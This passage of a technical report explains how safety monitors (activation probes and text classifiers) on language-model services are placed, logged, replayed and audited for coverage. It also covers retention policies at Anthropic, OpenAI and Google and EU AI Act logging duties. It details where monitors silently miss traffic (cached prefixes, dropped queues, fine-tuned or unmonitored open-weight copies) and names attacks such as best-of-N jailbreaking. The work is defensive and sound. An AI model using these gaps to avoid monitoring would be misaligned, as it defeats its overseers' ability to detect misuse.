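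| Where the model runs | Who can attach a probe | Who can attach a text classifier |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own service | The developer | The developer, and customers in their own applications |
| A cloud company's service | Whoever controls the engine there | The cloud company, customers, and the developer if it handles the traffic |
| Open weights at a hosting company | The host | The host and its customers |
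| Open weights on a user's own machines | The user | The user |

All three clouds offer text filters, but customers can loosen them, for example by choosing the asynchronous mode on Bedrock or Azure. These filters suit a company that wants to keep its chatbot from embarrassing it. They offer less protection against a customer who intends to misuse the model, so the developer or the cloud company needs monitors that customers can't change.

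For a model with closed weights, the developer and the cloud company have to agree on who runs the monitors. If the cloud company operates the inference engine, the developer can supply a probe with the model, but someone has to port it to that cloud's chips, set its threshold and confirm that it still runs after each update. If the developer operates the engine on rented machines, it can use the same software as in its own service.

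On December 1, 2026, AWS and Anthropic announced that customers will be able to run Claude in their own buildings. According to EconoTimes' *AWS and Anthropic Offer On-Site Claude to Enterprise Customers* (2026), the customer provides space and electricity, and AWS operates the equipment, which can include Trainium, Nvidia GPUs or both. A probe for this service would have to work on two kinds of chip at many separate sites. A classifier in Anthropic's own data centres would be easier to maintain, but text would have to leave the building, which some of these customers presumably want to avoid.

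A developer that releases a model's weights can't control whether others monitor it. OpenAI could publish a probe for GPT-OSS-120B, but it couldn't make Cerebras or any other host run it. A host may also quantize or fine-tune the model, and Duan's results suggest that the published probe would often stop working well after fine-tuning. Someone looking for an unmonitored copy can try one host after another, or download the weights and run the model without a monitor.

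## Logging, and measuring what the monitors missed

Even a developer who controls every machine can fail to notice that a monitor is missing part of the traffic, because most of the faults described so far produce no error message. An operator needs good logs and regular tests to find these gaps.

### Four things an operator can log

| Logged data | Size for the running example | What an investigator can learn from it |
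|---|---|---|
| Text of the prompt and reply | 35 KB | What the user asked for and received, and whether a newer classifier would flag it |
| Monitor verdicts | About 100 bytes | Which monitor raised an alarm, and how close the others came |
| Activations from all layers | 2.6 GB | What score a newer probe would have given |
| Serving events | A few hundred bytes | Whether a monitor read the text at all, and if not, why |

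A log of verdicts is ambiguous unless it also records the model build (the exact combination of weights, adapter, number format and engine version) and serving events such as cache hits, rejected drafts and handovers between machines. Without this information, a request with no alarm could be one where the probe found nothing or one where it never ran.

A monitor's score is worth logging as well as its verdict. An operator who lowers a threshold from 2.0 to 1.95 can then find every past request that scored between the two, even if their text is no longer stored.

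A million requests like the example would produce 35 GB of text and 2.6 million GB of activations each day, so few operators could keep activations for more than a small sample of requests.

### A minimal log record

An investigator who learns of a harmful exchange will want to know which version of the monitor read which tokens, and on which machine. A log can record this with one line for each stretch of tokens read by the same version on the same machine. Suppose the example runs on separate prefill and decode machines, and the operator replaced version 6 of the probe with version 7 while the system prompt was in the cache.

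| Tokens | Source | Model build | Probe version | Tokens scored | Activations discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6,144 | Cache, computed earlier on prefill machine P3 | M41 | 6 | 6,144 | 0 |
| 6,145–8,192 | Prefill machine P7 | M41 | 7 | 2,048 | 0 |
| 8,193–8,703 | Decode machine D2 | M41 | 7 | 511 | 0 |

The investigator can tell from this that version 7 never scored the system prompt. The last reply token, number 8,704, is missing because the reply ends once the model chooses it, so the model never processes it as input.

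The record also needs the request's identifier, the account, the time, the final score, the threshold, and any action taken, with the token at which the action took effect. If an operator also runs a text classifier, the record needs separate entries for it, since it may have processed a different part of the exchange.

With speculative decoding, D2 would process about 760 rows for the 511 tokens, so it has to log the rejected rows separately. P7 and D2 must use the same request identifier so that their records can be joined. Each machine should also number its records so that a lost one leaves a gap in the sequence.

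### Replaying the text instead of storing activations

An operator who keeps the text can recompute the activations later by running the text through the model again. Replaying the example request takes about a third of a second on one chip, so four chips could replay a million like it in under a day. If the operator replays only the 0.5% that a probe flagged, one chip can do it in half an hour.

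The replay has to feed the model the logged reply, because rounding differences could make a newly generated reply diverge from the one the user received. With the tokens fixed, rounding changes the activations only slightly.

For the same reason, the operator should log the reply's token numbers as well as its text. The model may have written "unsafe" as two tokens, "un" and "safe", while the tokenizer turns the finished word into a single token. A replay from the text would then produce activations for a sequence the model never processed. The token numbers for the example reply take only 2 KB.

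A replay on a different chip, or with another batch size or number format, still gives slightly different scores. A different model build can distort the scores much more, as Duan's tests of fine-tuned models showed, so the operator needs to keep the old weights and any adapters. The weights take up 16 GB for the example model.

A replay also leaves out whatever went wrong on the live machine. If the live probe read another user's row or counted rejected drafts, the replay gives the score that the probe should have produced. The operator can find these faults by replaying a random sample of requests and comparing the results with the logged scores. Rounding might explain a difference of 0.02, but if the log contains 0.3 and the replay gives 3.1, the live probe probably read the wrong data.

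### A coverage audit of the running example

An operator should measure coverage, the share of processed tokens that a monitor has evaluated, separately for each version of the monitor. In the example, the current probe scores the 2,048 new prompt tokens and the 512 reply tokens, but none of the 6,144 cached ones:

(2,048 + 512) / (8,192 + 512) = 2,560 / 8,704 = 29%

Leaving out the final reply token, which the model never processes, makes almost no difference to the percentage.

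If the engine stores the probe's state with each cache block, the probe continues from the end of the system prompt, and coverage rises to 100%. Coverage falls again if the probe runs asynchronously and its queue fills up. Khatri's slow probe missed about half of the activations, and the table uses the same loss rate for the example.

| Situation | Tokens scored by the current version | Coverage |
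|---|---|---|
| No stored state | 2,560 | 29% |
| No stored state, queue discards half of the reply | 2,304 | 26% |
| No stored state, queue discards half of all new tokens | 1,280 | 15% |
| Stored state from the current version | 8,704 | 100% |
| Stored state from the current version, queue discards half of the reply | 8,448 | 97% |
| Stored state from an older version | 2,560 | 29% |

A loss in a shared prefix affects more than one request. Suppose the queue discards one activation at token 150 when the engine first processes the system prompt. Only the nine complete blocks before it, or 144 tokens, have a valid state. Every later request that loads this prefix has 31% coverage until the engine recomputes the remaining blocks.

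The overall percentage can make a gap in coverage look better or worse than it is. Coverage of 29% may be acceptable if the probe has scored everything the user wrote and the company has checked its own system prompt separately. An audit should therefore count the company's text and the user's text separately. It should also count only accepted tokens, because including the roughly 250 rejected rows from speculative decoding would raise apparent coverage to 32%.

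For a last-token probe, the operator can measure the share of requests in which the probe ran at the right token. Coverage isn't a useful measure here because the probe scores only one token out of 8,704 even when it works perfectly.

### Test prompts for every machine

An operator can find a missing or faulty monitor by sending prompts that it should flag. Suppose one of 125 servers, handling 0.8% of the traffic, has no probe. If the router picks servers at random, the operator needs about 373 test prompts for a 95% chance of reaching that server. Sending one prompt directly to each server is certain to reach it and takes only 125 prompts.

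Direct tests bypass the gateway, though, so they can't detect a router that sends requests to the wrong model configuration. The operator also needs tests that take the same path as a customer's request. These should come from many accounts, because with "sticky" routing like Anthropic's in 2025, a single test account could reach the same healthy server every day.

Reusing the same test prompt can also cause a probe without stored state to miss the harmful passage, because most of the prompt may come from a cache on the second day. To test ordinary detection, the operator can put a random string at the start so that no cached block matches. Immediately resending that prompt with the same string tests whether the probe's state survives in the cache.

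A good set of tests covers the cases in which monitors tend to fail:

- a harmful passage that spans two prefill chunks
- a harmful reply to an innocent prompt
- a request that the decode machine handles alone
- a reply that moves to another machine partway through
- a full batch with speculative decoding turned on

The operator should check both that the system blocked the test prompt and that the log record matches the expected one, because a text classifier can block the prompt even when the probe is broken. Harmless prompts with known scores are also useful, because a small shift in all scores can go unnoticed when every test prompt scores far above the threshold.

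Test prompts can show that a monitor runs, but they contain only attacks that the operator already knows. To estimate how many real attacks get through, the operator could have a person or a more accurate classifier review a random sample of unflagged exchanges. Suppose the service leaves 995,000 exchanges a day unflagged, and reviewers find three harmful ones in a sample of 10,000. The best estimate is about 300 missed exchanges a day, but with so few cases the true number could plausibly be from 60 to 870. Even if the reviewers found none, the service could be missing up to about 300 a day. Sampling more heavily just below the probe's threshold would find more cases for the same effort, but it would give little information about attacks that receive very low scores.

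### Activity spread over many requests

A monitor can also read every token correctly and miss an attack when no single request looks dangerous enough. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* gives an example from OpenAI in which each request looks like ordinary research, but the requests together may reveal an attempted cyberattack. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* mentions best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker tries hundreds of slightly reworded versions of a prompt until one gets through.

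Account-level review looks for such patterns by combining the records of many requests. Even a simple count of flagged attempts helps. At the 26% success rate per attempt from the Gemini tests, an attacker with ten independent attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. If the monitor flags every failed attempt and the operator suspends the account after the third, the chance falls to 1 − 0.74³, or about 60%. An attacker can open more accounts, so the operator also has to look for links between accounts.

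Counting flags requires only verdicts and account identifiers, but recognising that several harmless-looking questions belong to one plan requires the text or something derived from it. For one of its own models, Google Cloud turns logged text into anonymised "shingles", a term that usually means short overlapping sequences of words. A 200-word prompt contains 196 sequences of five words. Changing one word alters at most five of them, so two variants of a jailbreak of that length that differ by one word would still share about 97% of their sequences.

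Reviewing the whole account can also clear an innocent user. A security researcher may trigger a cyber probe every day, and their other requests may make the legitimate purpose obvious. But the review also exposes much private work, so customers object to the storage it requires.

### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep

Many business customers have zero-retention contracts, under which the provider doesn't store prompts or replies after it has answered. The provider then has no text to replay, so any check that needs the text has to run while the engine is handling the request.

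Since June 2026, Anthropic has required 30 days of data retention for its most capable models. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the requirement covers all versions of Fable and Mythos from 5 to 5.2, unless Anthropic makes an exception. A company with a zero-retention contract can use these models by turning on retention for one workspace and leaving its other workspaces unchanged.

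| Service | Text the provider keeps | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Fable and Mythos | All prompts and replies | 30 days |
| Anthropic, older zero-retention contract | Only what its safety systems flag or the law requires | Up to 2 years if flagged |
| OpenAI's API, standard terms | Abuse logs that may include prompts and replies | Normally up to 30 days |
| OpenAI's API, zero retention | Images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material | Kept for manual review |
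| Google Cloud, most of Google's own models | Prompts that look suspicious | Up to 90 days |
| Google Cloud, Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive) | Prompts and replies, inside the customer's environment | Up to 30 days |
| Google Cloud, "Advanced AI" from other companies | All prompts and replies | Up to 30 days |
| Google's Gemini API for developers | All prompts, added context and replies | 55 days |

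The 55-day period comes from Google's *Abuse monitoring*, as of February 2026. On Google Cloud, the "Advanced AI" group includes Claude Fable and Mythos and OpenAI's GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna. Some projects can get an exemption if the model's developer agrees. Customers with a negotiated master agreement are exempt by default from the 90-day logging of suspicious prompts.

Zero retention doesn't remove every trace of a request. Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers under these contracts, so it can count an account's flags without the text. OpenAI can also, after written notice, declare a model ineligible for zero retention for a particular customer. It may keep exchanges that its classifiers flag and have people review them if doing so is necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.

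KV caches can outlast the request as well. Anthropic holds them only in memory until they expire. OpenAI may keep encrypted caches on the GPU machines for up to 24 hours. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* gives the same limit and explains that some models write caches to disk when memory runs out, which customers can turn off. A cache deserves protection similar to that of readable text, because recent research challenges the assumption that it can't be turned back into text.

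Both Anthropic and OpenAI now offer a compromise for businesses that can't accept ordinary retention. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) introduced Private Safety Processing in August. The existing checks for zero-retention customers judged each interaction separately. Under the new arrangement, the customer stores the text, and OpenAI's automated systems look for patterns across related requests. OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert, and its staff can't read the text unless the customer shares it.

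Anthropic's version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, also lets customers keep the data in their own cloud storage. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic for signs such as stolen credentials or attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons capabilities. Alerts go to the customer, whose staff review them.

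This suits a bank that wants to know if someone has stolen an employee's login. It is less reassuring if the customer is the attacker or never reads its alerts. OpenAI can use its limited signal to decide whether to act against an account, but without the text it may struggle to tell an attack from a false alarm. Neither announcement gives detection rates, so there is no public basis for comparing these systems with ordinary retention.

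### Logs from a sealed machine

Confidential computing restricts the operator by technical means as well as by contract. The model runs in an enclave, a part of the machine whose memory the hardware encrypts so that even the operator can't read it. The hardware also provides signed evidence of which software the enclave is running, which the customer can check in a process called attestation. Tinfoil, a company that serves models this way, keeps requests and their KV caches inside the enclave and doesn't write the caches to disk.

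The operator of such a system can still log what is visible from outside, such as the account, the time, the machine, and the size and timing of encrypted messages. A text classifier or probe can run inside the enclave, where it has the same access as on any other server. The enclave's software determines what information leaves the enclave. One verdict per request reveals little about the text, but a score for every token could reveal much more.

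Attestation can make the log's record of the probe version more trustworthy. If the software that the customer checks includes the probe, the signed evidence shows which version was installed. It doesn't show that the probe scored every token, so the enclave would also need to report its token counts.

Replay is difficult because the text normally disappears with the enclave's memory. The enclave could store an encrypted copy, but another enclave would need the key to read it later. Tinfoil says this problem of sharing keys among enclaves is why it doesn't keep caches on disk.

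### Record-keeping under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, including those that sort job applications and some AI in regulated products such as medical devices, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). The records must help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates.

The article doesn't mention tokens, probes or caches. It specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must record the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

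Providers, the companies that put a system on the market, must keep the logs they control for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The European Commission's *Article 26* gives the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system.

None of these duties applies yet. They take effect on December 2, 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and on August 2, 2028 for those in regulated products, under a regulation the European Union adopted in July 2026. Systems on the market before the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even without such a change.

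Ordinary serving logs may not be enough to satisfy Article 12 of the EU AI Act. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, model versions and errors don't show how people and the system shared the work. For example, the logs might look normal even if a recruiter accepted every ranking without reading it. This is one interpretation of the law, and Article 12 can also be read more narrowly.

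The assistant in the running example probably isn't high-risk when it answers a question about a few pasted pages. If an employer used it to rank job applicants, the employer would need to keep its own logs, because a model provider that deletes its records after 30 days wouldn't have them six months later.
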